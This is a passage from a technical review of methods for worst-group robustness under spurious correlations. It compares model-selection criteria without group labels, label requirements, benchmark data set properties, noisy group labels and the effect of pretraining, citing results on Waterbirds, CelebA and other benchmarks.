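The mean loss is small partly because of which data sets went into it. In CheXpert, MIMIC-CXR and MIMICNotes, three of the six, the attribute is almost unrelated to the class. Their normalized mutual information, which is 0 for no association and 1 for a perfect one, is 0.01 or less, and selecting by worst-class accuracy loses less than a point on each. Four of the 12 data sets have a value above 0.1, and the losses on these are 0.8 points on Waterbirds, 1.5 on MetaShift (cats and dogs, indoors or outdoors), 5.0 on CelebA and 6.9 on CXRMultisite. CXRMultisite contains chest X-rays, with the hospital as the spurious attribute, and every criterion that Yang and colleagues tried lost at least 6.2 points on it. The loss also varies widely between runs. On CelebA its standard deviation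 is 6.3 points, which is larger than the mean.

How well class accuracy tracks minority-group accuracy depends mostly on how common the minority group is within its class in the validation set. A class's accuracy is the average of its groups' accuracies, weighted by their sizes. In the Waterbirds validation set, half of the waterbirds are on land, so a 10-point fall in that group's accuracy lowers the accuracy for waterbirds by 5 points. Men are only 6% of the blond people in CelebA's validation set, so the same fall among blond men lowers the accuracy for blond people by 0.6 points, which is easy to miss among ordinary fluctuations between checkpoints. Most people's validation data will be a random sample, which resembles CelebA more than Waterbirds in this respect.

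The balanced backgrounds in Waterbirds can make average accuracy a usable criterion. When Jo and colleagues ran their optimal transport method without group labels and selected models by mean validation accuracy, it scored 89.3% on Waterbirds, against 90.9% for the standard version. They note that the validation set must be representative of the test data. JTT's loss of 24.2 points on the same data set may have come from a different kind of average. Liu and colleagues weighted groups by their shares of the training set when averaging test accuracy, and may have done the same for validation.

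Losses can be larger when worst-class accuracy is used to choose the hyperparameters as well as the stopping point. Yang and colleagues' full results include 17 methods, each selected once by worst-group and once by worst-class validation accuracy. The mean loss from dropping the group labels was 0.1 points on Waterbirds, 4.8 on CivilComments and 5.7 on CelebA. On CelebA, some methods, such as ERM, lost nothing, while class reweighting fell from 81.5% to 69.6% and JTT from 66.0% to 48.3%. Four methods that balance or reweight classes scored between 78% and 83% when selected with group labels, and each lost between 8 and 14 points without them.

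Selecting by worst-class accuracy could lower ERM's worst-group accuracy only slightly, because all of ERM's candidates did poorly on blond men. Methods that can do well on blond men probably produce both good and bad candidates, and worst-class accuracy is often too similar between them to identify the good ones. Selecting by it therefore lowers worst-group accuracy most for these methods.

Some of the shortfall relative to the oracle would remain even with group labels, since no one can select on the test set in practice. Yang and colleagues selected on the test set in their benchmark's full-label setting to show the best each method could do. This probably explains much of the 5-point gap on CelebA between ERM's scores in that setting and with validation labels. The full-label scores are better read as upper limits than as results to expect in practice.

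Worst-class accuracy is still the best simple selection criterion to default to without group labels. *Improving Group Robustness on Spurious Correlation via Evidential Alignment* (2025) compares average, worst-class and worst-group accuracy as criteria, and uses worst-class accuracy when there are no group labels.

### Selecting on inferred groups

Another option is to infer groups in the validation set and select models by accuracy on those groups, as Pezeshki and colleagues do with XRM. Their results are the strongest evidence so far that inferred groups can replace group labels used only for selection, since Group DRO did about as well with XRM's groups as with the true ones.

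However, XRM's twin networks supply the groups for both training and selection, so their mistakes affect both. If they treat the core feature as spurious, training will suppress that feature, and models that ignore it will get higher validation scores. Subsampling also did poorly on CivilComments even with selection on XRM's groups. Errors in GEORGE's clusters can likewise affect both training and selection, because it selects the checkpoint with the highest accuracy on its worst validation cluster.

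Garg and colleagues tune their neural classification trees by pseudo worst-group accuracy. They sort validation images by the node that the tree predicts for them, using the four nodes that exist after the first split, and take the lowest accuracy among the four. They accept a deeper tree only if its score is no more than

1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

below the best score so far, where p is that best score and n is the number of images in the worst node. The margin keeps them from rejecting a deeper tree because of sampling noise.

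To check the criterion, they measured its rank correlation with true worst-group accuracy during training. A correlation of 1 would mean that the two measures rank the checkpoints identically.

| Data set | Rank correlation |
|---|---|
| CelebA | 0.92 |
| Coloured digits | 0.90 |
| Waterbirds | 0.87 |
| Skin lesions | 0.71 |
| Digits with few eights | 0.43 |

The correlation is weakest for the digits with few eights, where the first stage's mistakes poorly identified the minority group. Poor selection could do little harm there, because ERM alone already did as well as the tree.

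The two measures could correlate strongly and still disagree on the best late checkpoint, because both probably rise early in training. The pseudo score also measures something slightly different from worst-group accuracy. Each node belongs to one class, so its accuracy is the share of images sent there that belong to that class, which is a form of precision. Yang and colleagues found that precision and worst-group accuracy can move in opposite directions. This doesn't seem to have been a problem on CelebA, where the pseudo score fell from 70.2% to 65.7% between the second and third stages of the tree and true worst-group accuracy fell from 86.1% to 82.0%.

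Tsirigotis and colleagues (2023), in *Group Robust Classification Without Any Group Information*, use a deliberately biased classifier to form the groups. They sort validation examples into cells by true label y and the biased classifier's prediction b, and score a model by

(1/K²) × Σ accuracy in cell (y, b),

where K is the number of classes and the sum runs over all K² cells. They call this bias-unsupervised validation. On Waterbirds, the cell for waterbirds that the biased classifier labels as landbirds should contain mostly waterbirds on land. The score gives this cell a quarter of the total weight, however few images it has. Taking the lowest cell accuracy instead of the mean would give an approximation of worst-group accuracy, but a noisier one.

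The criterion assumes that the biased classifier follows the spurious attribute closely, and how closely depends on the validation set. Suppose that it follows the attribute 90% of the time in every group:

| Cell | Minority examples | Majority examples | Minority share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds labelled as landbirds, Waterbirds validation set | 120 | 13 | 90% |
| Blond people labelled as not blond, CelebA validation set | 164 | 287 | 36% |

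The same biased classifier gives a clean group on Waterbirds and a mixed one on CelebA, although the share of men in the mixed cell is still six times their share among all blond people. If the biased classifier learns the core feature instead, the cells where it disagrees with the label will contain mostly difficult or mislabelled images, and the criterion may favour a model that agrees with the wrong labels. If it makes no mistakes, those cells are empty and the score is undefined.

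Tsirigotis and colleagues also use the criterion to tune how long the biased classifier trains. This is risky because changing that classifier changes the cells. A version that missed the spurious attribute could produce mixed cells on which every model scores well. Pseudo worst-group accuracy has a similar weakness, since each tree defines the groups on which it is scored. XRM avoids this by fixing the groups before it tunes the final model.

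### How many labels selection needs

If a model classifies a share p of a group correctly, its measured accuracy on n examples from that group has a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/n). At a true accuracy of 90%, the standard error is 2.6 percentage points with the 133 waterbirds on land in the Waterbirds validation set, 8.3 with 13 examples and 11.3 with 7.

Liu and colleagues tested how this noise affects JTT by tuning it on smaller and smaller subsets of the validation set. The next table shows their results alongside the expected number of examples in the smallest group, assuming each subset keeps the original group proportions.

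| Share of validation set | Waterbirds on land | Standard error at 90% | JTT on Waterbirds | Blond men | Standard error at 90% | JTT on CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 133 | 2.6 points | 86.7% | 182 | 2.2 points | 81.1% |
| A fifth | 27 | 5.8 points | 84.0% | 36 | 5.0 points | 81.1% |
| A tenth | 13 | 8.3 points | 86.9% | 18 | 7.1 points | 81.1% |
| A twentieth | 7 | 11.3 points | 76.0% | 9 | 10.0 points | 82.2% |

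When Liu and colleagues reduced the validation set to a twentieth of its original size, worst-group accuracy dropped by 10.7 points on Waterbirds and was unaffected on CelebA. Their caption attributes the drop to CelebA, but their reported numbers show that it occurred on Waterbirds.

The standard errors alone don't explain such different outcomes, since nine examples give a hardly more precise estimate than seven. JTT's identical scores on CelebA at the three larger sizes suggest that the same settings were selected each time, probably because they were far better than the alternatives. A noisy estimate is enough to separate a model at 81% from one at 41%, but not to choose between several good ones. Luck also plays a part, as on Waterbirds, where a tenth of the labels led to a better model than a fifth did.

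The noise is a bigger problem when the search covers many candidates. A model that correctly classifies 70% of waterbirds on land has an 8% chance of getting all seven right. Among 50 independent candidates of that quality, about four would get a perfect score, and no better model could beat them. With 13 examples, each candidate's chance of a perfect score is only 1%. Checkpoints from the same run make similar mistakes, so a lucky perfect score is less likely among 50 checkpoints than among 50 separate runs.

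*Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* describes this problem on a version of CelebA with very few minority examples for validation. The researchers applied a correction at layer 1 of the network because validation performance peaked there, but layer 6 did best on the test set. They warn that an extensive search may find a model that classifies two minority examples correctly by chance. A model that is right half the time would get both right in one case out of four.

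Comparing models on the same images reduces the noise somewhat, because only the images on which they disagree affect the difference in accuracy. If two models disagree on 10% of the 133 waterbirds on land, the standard error of that difference is about 2.7 points, compared with 3.7 if each model were tested on a separate 133 images.

At 90% accuracy, a standard error of 5 points requires 36 examples from the rarest group, 3 points requires 100, and 2 points requires 225. A random sample with Waterbirds' training proportions would need about 8,600 images to include 100 waterbirds on land. The full validation set therefore makes selection easier than a random sample of the same size would, and with such a sample most people would be in the situation shown in the third row of the table.

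### Fitting on the labels or keeping some back

Using group labels for selection can never do better than the best model training has already produced, whereas fitting on them can change the model itself. This supports Kirichenko and colleagues' advice to fit on any available group labels. The argument is strongest for small sets. With a twentieth of the Waterbirds labels, JTT was at least 11 points behind each of the three validation-group methods tested at that size.

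Group-labelled examples used to fit a model are no longer reliable for choosing its hyperparameters or checkpoint. DFR's last layer can fit its balanced Waterbirds subset perfectly in many ways, so accuracy on those images is a poor guide to which penalty strength or checkpoint will work best on new data.

Holding some labels back for selection seems to reduce accuracy only slightly. The validation-group methods lost little accuracy with 95% fewer labels, and Jo and colleagues' method reached 89.8% with roughly 60 reference examples, 1.1 points below its result with the full set. *Evidential Alignment* reserves half of the validation set only for selection. With 133 examples in the smallest group, halving the set raises the standard error from 2.6 to 3.7 points, which is usually acceptable.

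With only 13 examples, a fixed, even split would leave six or seven for selection, so cross-validation is a better option. It divides the labelled examples into several parts, fits on all but one, tests on the part left out, and repeats until every part has been used for testing. All 13 examples then contribute to the selection score, and the final fit can use all of them. Choosing a method with few settings to tune, such as DFR, also helps, because each additional setting tried is another chance for one to score well by luck.

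Both procedures tend to overestimate how well the chosen model will do, because the winning score is partly luck. The 2026 reproducibility study reports this kind of overestimate in its own results. Anyone who has to report worst-group accuracy, or decide whether a model is safe to deploy, needs a third set of labels not used for fitting or selection.

Checking labels carefully matters more when the same labels serve several purposes. When Jo and colleagues randomly changed 30% of the class labels in their reference set, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds fell from 90.9% to 82.5%.

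Group labels also protect only against the attribute that someone thought to label. Liu and colleagues note that labelling even a small validation set requires knowing about the spurious correlation in advance. Yang and colleagues add that making a model rely less on one spurious attribute can make it rely more on another, an effect their benchmark could not measure because it considers one attribute at a time. A practitioner who suspects a second attribute can check with little extra labelling, since those labels are needed only for evaluation on the held-back set.

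## Which data sets favour which family

Group labels help much more on some data sets than on others. How much they help depends on how quickly a network learns the spurious feature, what kind of imbalance the data have, how accurate the labels are, and which pretrained network is used as the starting point.

### How quickly the network learns the spurious feature

Most group-inference methods look for minority examples among an early model's mistakes, so they work best when the network learns the spurious feature long before the core feature. Joshi, Xue and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Challenges and Opportunities in Improving Worst-Group Generalization in Presence of Spurious Features*, as part of a benchmark that covered eight methods and five image data sets and involved training over 5,000 models.

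The SpuCoSun data set has a fast version and a slow version. The task is to recognise four kinds of scene, and the spurious attribute is an object that an image generator added to each picture. Recreational scenes, for example, usually contain sports equipment. In the fast version, the equipment is always a golf ball. In the slow version, it can be a basketball, golf ball or tennis ball, which a network takes longer to learn, though it still learns the object before the scene. In both versions, 98.5% of the images in each class contain the usual kind of object.

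The table gives worst-group accuracies. SPARE clusters an early model's outputs within each class and then samples the clusters equally. PDE starts training on a small group-balanced subset and gradually adds the rest of the data.

| Method | Family | Fast | Slow | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | – | 21.9% | 29.3% | +7.4 |
| JTT | Group-inference | 63.5% | 55.8% | −7.7 |
| SPARE | Group-inference | 66.3% | 62.2% | −4.1 |
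| EIIL | Group-inference | 64.4% | 65.9% | +1.5 |
| Spread Spurious Attribute | Validation-group | 66.0% | 68.7% | +2.7 |
| DFR | Validation-group | 68.2% | 67.3% | −0.9 |
| Group balancing | Group-known | 64.4% | 69.9% | +5.5 |
| Group DRO | Group-known | 64.7% | 65.5% | +0.8 |
| PDE | Group-known | 66.0% | 67.6% | +1.6 |

In the fast version, the group-inference methods average 64.7% and the group-known methods 65.0%, so group labels add almost nothing. In the slow version, the averages are 61.3% and 67.7%. Joshi and colleagues found that the inference methods put more minority examples in the majority groups in the slow version. They attribute this to the network already using the scene to some extent early in training, which lets it classify some minority examples correctly.

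The problem affects JTT and SPARE more than the rest of the family. In the slow version, EIIL is 1.7 points behind PDE and slightly ahead of Group DRO, although Joshi and colleagues describe it as far behind the methods that use known groups.

Practitioners with a small group-labelled set can check for this problem before training a final model by measuring how many of the labelled minority examples the method identifies. Joshi and colleagues found that the accuracy of the inferred groups correlated with final worst-group accuracy, though less strongly for SPARE. They estimate that tuning group inference this way takes about 100 times less computation than training a second model for every setting.

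### More groups and more classes

The same benchmark includes data sets with 4 to 16 groups. SpuCoAnimals has two kinds of bird and two kinds of dog, each with a typical background. The table shows worst-group accuracy averaged over the methods in each family.

| Data set | Classes | Groups | ERM | Group-inference | Validation-group | Group-known |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 2 | 4 | 80.1% | 86.1% | 87.9% | 88.0% |
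| CelebA | 2 | 4 | 78.7% | 82.3% | 89.3% | 89.7% |
| UrbanCars | 2 | 8 | 56.8% | 75.9% | 80.3% | 82.0% |
| SpuCoAnimals | 4 | 8 | 39.0% | 61.3% | 65.5% | 69.0% |
| SpuCoSun (slow) | 4 | 16 | 29.3% | 61.3% | 68.0% | 67.7% |

All three families do worse on the data sets with more groups. Joshi and colleagues report that the gap between average and worst-group accuracy grows from at most 5 points with 4 groups to 18 points with 16, but they caution that the data sets also differ in other ways. Chance also contributes to the gap, because the lowest of many noisy measurements tends to be an underestimate. SpuCoSun has about 250 test images per group, so if the true accuracy were 75% in all 16 groups, the lowest measured accuracy would average about 70%.

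The number of groups does not clearly favour one family. The group-known methods lead the group-inference methods by 7.4 points on CelebA, which has 4 groups, and by 6.4 points on SpuCoSun, which has 16. The validation-group methods stay close to the group-known ones, but they benefit from balanced validation sets. The SpuCoSun validation set has about 100 images from each group. In a random sample with the training proportions, each minority group would make up 0.125% of the images, so finding 100 from any one of them would require labelling about 80,000 images.

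Data sets with more groups seem to favour group balancing, which draws every batch equally from all groups, over Group DRO. Group balancing scored higher on every data set except CelebA, and its largest lead was 4.4 points on SpuCoSun. Each SpuCoSun class has three minority groups of equal size, yet Group DRO gave them very different weights. Joshi and colleagues suggest that it overfits one of them. This can't happen on Waterbirds, where each class has only one minority group.

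On data with four classes, methods with higher worst-group accuracy tended to have lower average accuracy. On SpuCoAnimals, JTT had a worst-group accuracy of 57.4% and an average accuracy of 83.6%, while PDE had 70.1% and 78.7%.

### The type of imbalance

A group can be rare for several reasons, and Yang and colleagues separate them by writing a classifier's prediction as a product of three terms. With y for the class, a for the attribute and "core" for the core features,

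P(y | input) = [P(core | y) / P(core)] × [P(a | y, core) / P(a | core)] × P(y).

The first term is the legitimate evidence. A spurious correlation distorts the second term because the attribute is more common in one class than in the others. Attribute imbalance, where some attribute values are much rarer than others, also affects this term. Class imbalance distorts the third. In a fourth case, attribute generalization, some attribute values are missing from the training data.

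Yang and colleagues then trained the feature layers and the final classifier separately, balancing the data for one or the other. They classified each of their 12 data sets by its dominant type of shift and measured how many points worst-group accuracy changed from ERM.

| Part trained on balanced data | Spurious correlation | Attribute imbalance | Class imbalance | Missing attribute values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
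| Feature layers | −0.3 | +1.1 | −0.2 | −0.4 |
| Final classifier | +8.1 | 0.0 | +11.9 | −0.4 |

Refitting the last layer therefore looks promising for spurious correlations and rare classes, but not for the other two types. However, the paper's default setting has no group labels, so balancing means balancing the classes. If that applies here, the zero under attribute imbalance is unsurprising. For example, MultiNLI's three classes are already equal in size, so balancing them changes nothing. In that case, we would learn little from the experiment about balancing the true groups.

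Results on individual data sets show more clearly where group labels are worth collecting. The next table gives worst-group accuracies obtained without any group labels, so Group DRO uses the classes as its groups.

| Data set | Types of shift | ERM | JTT | DFR | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CheXpert | Attribute and class imbalance | 41.7% | 60.4% | 75.8% | 74.7% |
| CXRMultisite | Spurious correlation, attribute and class imbalance | 50.1% | 57.9% | 60.8% | 59.2% |
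| MetaShift | Spurious correlation | 82.1% | 82.6% | 81.4% | 83.1% |
| MIMIC-CXR | Attribute imbalance | 68.6% | 64.9% | 67.1% | 67.4% |

On CheXpert, DFR and Group DRO without group labels gain more than 30 points over ERM, so class balancing is worth trying before paying for annotation when a class is rare. On MetaShift, where the smallest group makes up 8.6% of the training images, ERM does well and all four methods are within two points of one another. On MIMIC-CXR, none of the alternatives beats ERM.

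When a group is missing from the training data, labelling more of the same data won't help, so the money is better spent finding examples of that group.

### Why MultiNLI favours Group DRO

MultiNLI is the only standard data set on which Group DRO clearly beats balancing and DFR. Part of the reason is that its smallest group is not its hardest. Balancing considers only group size, while Group DRO gives more weight to groups with higher loss.

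Another possible explanation is that Group DRO learns better features. Yang and colleagues classify MultiNLI as a case of attribute imbalance, the only type for which balanced training of the feature layers helped. They conclude that ERM features are not good enough for such data. But the gain from balanced training was only 1.1 points, much less than Group DRO's lead.

In the last-layer experiment by Nguyen and colleagues, Group DRO scored at least 11 points higher than group subsampling or reweighting on the same frozen ERM features. Better features therefore cannot explain its lead there, which suggests that the weighting does.

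For MultiNLI, the case for using Group DRO is therefore stronger than the case for labelling the whole training set. With similar data, one could run Group DRO on the last layer alone, although Nguyen and colleagues had group labels for 30% of the training set, or about 62,000 pairs.

### Measuring how much the spurious correlation matters

Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun (2024), in *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks*, propose a score for how much a spurious correlation adds to the difficulty of a task. They argue that the difficulty depends on how strongly the attribute goes with the label, how easily the model can learn the attribute, and how easily it can learn the intended feature. Mutual information between attribute and label captures only the first. Their score, K, compares two trained models on the worst test group:

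K = log [P(labels | inputs, reweighted model) / P(labels | inputs, ERM model)]

Judging by the size of its values, K appears to be a per-example average that uses natural logarithms. If so, it equals the amount by which group reweighting lowers the cross-entropy loss on the worst group, compared with ERM. A K of 1.32 would then mean that the model trained with group reweighting typically gives the correct label 3.7 times the probability that ERM gives it.

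The table shows K for several data sets and the method that scored highest on each in Bell and colleagues' own runs. LISA blends pairs of examples, much like the version of Mixup that Han and Zou used. CBLoss gives more weight to rare classes, and focal loss to examples that the model classifies poorly. Citybirds is a version of Waterbirds with urban and rural backgrounds.

| Data set | K | Best method | Worst-group accuracy |
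|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 2.39 | DFR | 87.8% |
| CheXpert | 1.35 | CBLoss | 75.1% |
| Waterbirds | 1.32 | LISA | 87.0% |
| Citybirds | 1.32 | Group reweighting | 90.5% |
| CivilComments | 1.00 | Group DRO | 72.5% |
| MetaShift | 0.18 | Group resampling | 80.0% |
| MultiNLI | −0.15 | Group DRO | 75.6% |
| NICO++ | −0.47 | Focal loss | 37.8% |

K changed as intended when Bell and colleagues altered the data. It rose when they strengthened the correlation in Waterbirds or CelebA and when they made the birds harder to see, and it fell when they added noise to the backgrounds. The negative value for MultiNLI means that reweighting slightly worsened predictions on the worst group, which fits the failure of fixed weights described above. Group labels can still help on MultiNLI, since Group DRO did well with them. K also depends on the type of network, so Bell and colleagues do not compare its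 values for text, where they used BERT, with those for images, where they used ResNet-50.

They developed the score because benchmarks disagree about which methods are best. Across methods, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds is only mildly correlated with accuracy on CelebA, and it is negatively correlated with accuracy on NICO++, an image collection with 60 classes and six contexts. In the SubpopBench results they analysed, DFR was the best method on Waterbirds and the second worst on NICO++.

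In SubpopBench's results without group labels, DFR has the highest worst-group accuracy on NICO++, 38.0%. That score is very noisy because the data set has up to 360 groups and only 17,483 test images, or about 49 per group. Some groups also have no training examples, which makes NICO++ a poor test of methods for spurious correlations.

Bell and colleagues recommend computing K for one's own data, finding the benchmark with the closest value, and using the method that does best on that benchmark. To test this, they treated each of eight data sets in turn as the new problem and compared the procedure with two simpler rules, each of which always chose the same method. The procedure did best, or tied for best, on five of the eight.

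The differences were small, however. On average, the recipe scored about 0.3 points higher than always using Group DRO and about 0.5 points lower than always using group resampling. Most of the 0.5-point gap came from MetaShift, where the recipe chose LISA based on the closest benchmark. LISA scored 72.3% there, and group resampling scored 80.0%. Waterbirds and Citybirds also have the same K but different best methods. K is therefore more useful for judging whether a published benchmark resembles a new problem than for choosing between methods with similar scores.

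K can't help someone decide whether to collect group labels, because calculating it requires those labels for both the training set, to train the reweighted model, and the test set, to identify the worst group. Bell and colleagues also found that errors in the attribute labels make the score less reliable.

### Wrong group labels

All the comparisons so far assume that the group labels are correct. Stromberg, Ayyagari and colleagues studied how wrong labels affect last-layer retraining in *Robustness to Subpopulation Shift with Domain Label Noise* (2024). They cite earlier work that found error rates of up to 40% in human labels for image classes, and suspect that labels for spurious attributes are similarly noisy.

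Their model has two equally common classes, and a minority group in each makes up a share π of the data. If each attribute label is wrong with probability p, the share of examples labelled as belonging to one of these minority groups is

π_p = (1 − p)π + p(1/2 − π).

The second term is the problem. Majority examples are so numerous that even a small error rate puts many of them in the minority group. After someone balances the data by the noisy labels, the true share of each minority group is

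(1 − p)π / (4π_p) + pπ / (4(1/2 − π_p)).

The next table applies this to a correlation of 95%, where the two minority groups together make up 5% of the data.

| Wrong attribute labels | True minority share after balancing |
|---|---|
| 0% | 50% |
| 1% | 42% |
| 5% | 25% |
| 10% | 16% |
| 20% | 9% |
| 50% | 5% |

An error rate of 5% thus halves the minority share. Stromberg and colleagues proved that, in this model with unlimited data, subsampling and reweighting have the same worst-group accuracy. That accuracy falls steadily to the level of ordinary training as p approaches one half. If the groups start out equal in size, random errors do not change their shares.

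When researchers refitted the last layer on half of each validation set after adding errors to its attribute labels, accuracy fell considerably on CelebA and MultiNLI. It barely changed on Waterbirds, because that validation set already has balanced backgrounds, and it changed little on CivilComments, whose attribute is fairly balanced. Waterbirds is therefore a poor data set for testing whether a method tolerates wrong group labels.

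Stromberg and colleagues compared these results with RAD-UW, a group-inference method that uses no group labels for fitting. It first fits a linear classifier to the network's features with a strong L1 penalty, so that the classifier relies mainly on the spurious feature. It then does a second fit that gives more weight to the examples the first classifier got wrong. RAD-UW scored 83.5% on CelebA and beat the methods that used group labels once 10% of those labels were wrong. They conclude that robustness to label errors requires ignoring group labels.

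That advice goes too far, because they tuned every method on the other half of the validation set, which had correct group labels, and someone with such a set could fit the last layer on part of it. Checking labels also takes less work than it sounds. Half of CelebA's validation set contains about 91 blond men and 1,437 blond women. With 10% errors, about 82 of the men and 144 of the women would carry the label "blond man". Reviewing those 226 images would be enough to remove the women, though it would miss the nine men labelled as women.

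The training method may matter too. Sohoni and colleagues found that random errors did little harm with Group DRO, which can keep raising the weight of a diluted minority group as long as that group has the highest loss. Stromberg and colleagues tested only subsampling and reweighting.

### Machine-made labels and very small minority groups

*Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* tested DFR and Group DRO under much harsher conditions. Most of its data sets had 800 training and 200 validation images, with eight training and two validation images in each minority group. The networks were not pretrained. The researchers ran each method with the true group labels and again with labels from SpRAy, which clusters heatmaps much as ExMap does.

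The table gives worst-group accuracies for the five cases in which SpRAy produced usable labels. In the symmetric versions both classes have a minority group, and in the asymmetric versions only one does. Squares contains synthetic images whose spurious attribute is background brightness. Smiling adds a watermark to CelebA faces. Camelyon17 contains tissue images from two hospitals. Follicles contains microscope images of ovarian follicles and is somewhat larger than the other data sets.

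| Data set | Before correction | DFR, true labels | DFR, SpRAy labels | Group DRO, true labels | Group DRO, SpRAy labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squares, symmetric | 1.8% | 4.8% | 5.0% | 50.3% | 49.0% |
| Squares, asymmetric | 12.0% | 50.0% | 45.2% | 58.8% | 56.0% |
| Smiling, symmetric | 7.3% | 34.1% | 18.8% | 4.8% | 40.8% |
| Camelyon17, asymmetric | 42.1% | 60.5% | 57.5% | 75.6% | 38.6% |
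| Follicles | 48.1% | 70.8% | 66.7% | 66.7% | 59.3% |

On average, DFR scored 5.4 points lower with machine-made labels than with true ones, and Group DRO 2.5 points lower, but individual results vary too much for these averages to mean much. On Smiling, Group DRO scored 36 points higher with SpRAy's labels than with the true ones, even though only 20% of the images SpRAy assigned to one minority group belonged there. The likely cause is model selection, since two validation images per minority group are too few to identify a good checkpoint reliably.

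The study probably understates what DFR can do. To give every method the same data, the researchers refitted the last layer on 32 images the network had trained on. In most cases the network already classified all of them correctly, which left little to learn from them.

SpRAy is also a laborious substitute for annotation. Automatic clustering almost never worked, so the researchers drew the clusters by hand after inspecting many visualizations, and they knew which attribute they were looking for. Even so, they could not get usable labels for all the groups in four of the nine cases.

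When a minority group has very few examples, even correct group labels may not raise worst-group accuracy much. In a version of CelebA where the task is to predict hair colour and each minority group has eight training images, worst-group accuracy was 38.2% before correction, 35.8% with DFR and 39.4% with Group DRO, both using the true group labels.

Counterfactual knowledge distillation did better by creating new examples. It alters each image until the network changes its prediction, and a teacher then checks whether the true class has changed. If it has not, the method adds the altered image to the training set with its original label, as an example where the spurious feature is misleading. Its worst-group accuracy was 52.1% on that version of CelebA and averaged 64.1% over the five cases in the table, compared with 51.2% for Group DRO with true labels. The method needs no group labels,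 but the teacher in these experiments was a network trained on balanced data, an advantage that DFR and Group DRO did not have.

### Several spurious attributes

Labelling one spurious attribute can leave another in place. In UrbanCars, the background and a second object each match the type of car in 95% of the images. If someone labels only the background and balances the groups, the background stops predicting the type of car. But the second object still matches the type of car in about 95% of the images in each group, so it remains as useful a shortcut as before.

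According to Joshi and colleagues, the makers of UrbanCars observed this kind of trade-off, with methods that raised accuracy on one attribute's minority groups often lowering it on the other's. Joshi and colleagues then tuned each method more carefully and improved worst-group accuracy by 23% on average and up to 37%. However, they used eight groups defined by both attributes, so their result applies when both are labelled. Even then, both attributes are misleading in only about ten training images per class.

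Group-inference methods don't require anyone to name the spurious attribute, which helps when there is a second one that nobody knows about. But the inferred groups may reflect a different attribute from the one that matters most. In the 2026 reproducibility study, SpRAy grouped some of the tissue images by a black bar at the edge instead of by hospital, and some of the CelebA images by background colour instead of by gender. Such clusters are worth inspecting even when they are useless for the original purpose, because they can reveal a shortcut that nobody thought to label.

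### The pretrained network

A stronger pretrained network can matter more than the choice of family. In *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations*, Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues trained networks with ERM, reweighting and Group DRO, then refitted each network's last layer on group-balanced validation data. On Waterbirds, refitting raised worst-group accuracy from 68.8% to 91.1% for ERM and lowered it slightly, from 90.6% to 90.0%, for Group DRO. Across four image and two text data sets, no method's features beat ERM's by more than one or two points.

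Group DRO's advantage over ERM therefore comes mainly from a better final layer. Refitting that layer did not improve the best Group DRO models, which suggests that it was already close to optimal. This helps explain why Group DRO and DFR are nearly tied overall.

Izmailov and colleagues also varied the architecture and pretraining, testing 78 models on Waterbirds and 78 on CelebA. On both data sets, the models with the highest average accuracy also had the highest worst-group accuracy after DFR. The best was a large ConvNeXt, a modern convolutional network pretrained on about 22,000 categories of image. Its worst-group accuracy after DFR was 97.2% on Waterbirds and 92.2% on CelebA, higher than the published results for every family with the usual ResNet-50.

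Better pretraining narrows the gap between ERM and DFR on Waterbirds, but not on CelebA. On Waterbirds, refitting added 22 points to a ResNet-50 and 8 to the ConvNeXt, which had already reached 88.9% with ERM. On CelebA, no model exceeded 51% with ERM, but the best reached 92.2% after refitting. Izmailov and colleagues did not tune ERM for worst-group accuracy, so part of the CelebA gap reflects tuning. Still, a model can learn good features without its final layer using them well.

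Waterbirds may also be too easy for modern pretrained networks. A ConvNeXt that had never trained on Waterbirds reached 94% after DFR fitted a last layer, and further training on the data set raised this only to 94.3%. The network's pretraining data included many of the same bird species. Results on Waterbirds are therefore weak evidence of how well a method would learn features for medical scans or other images unlike those in the pretraining data.

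Architecture seems to matter less than pretraining. Izmailov and colleagues saw no qualitative difference between convolutional networks and vision transformers. Yang and colleagues got mixed results when they compared the two, and found that on text, the basic BERT model was competitive with other language models of similar design.

Pretraining with CLIP, which learns from images paired with captions, does not remove the problem either. When Joshi and colleagues used a CLIP-pretrained ResNet-50 on SpuCoAnimals and SpuCoSun, ERM's worst-group accuracy was still below 40% on both. Group-known methods averaged 6 to 8 points higher than group-inference methods, except when the network learned the spurious feature quickly. All these networks are small compared with the leading models of 2026, so the gaps may differ for the models people fine-tune today.
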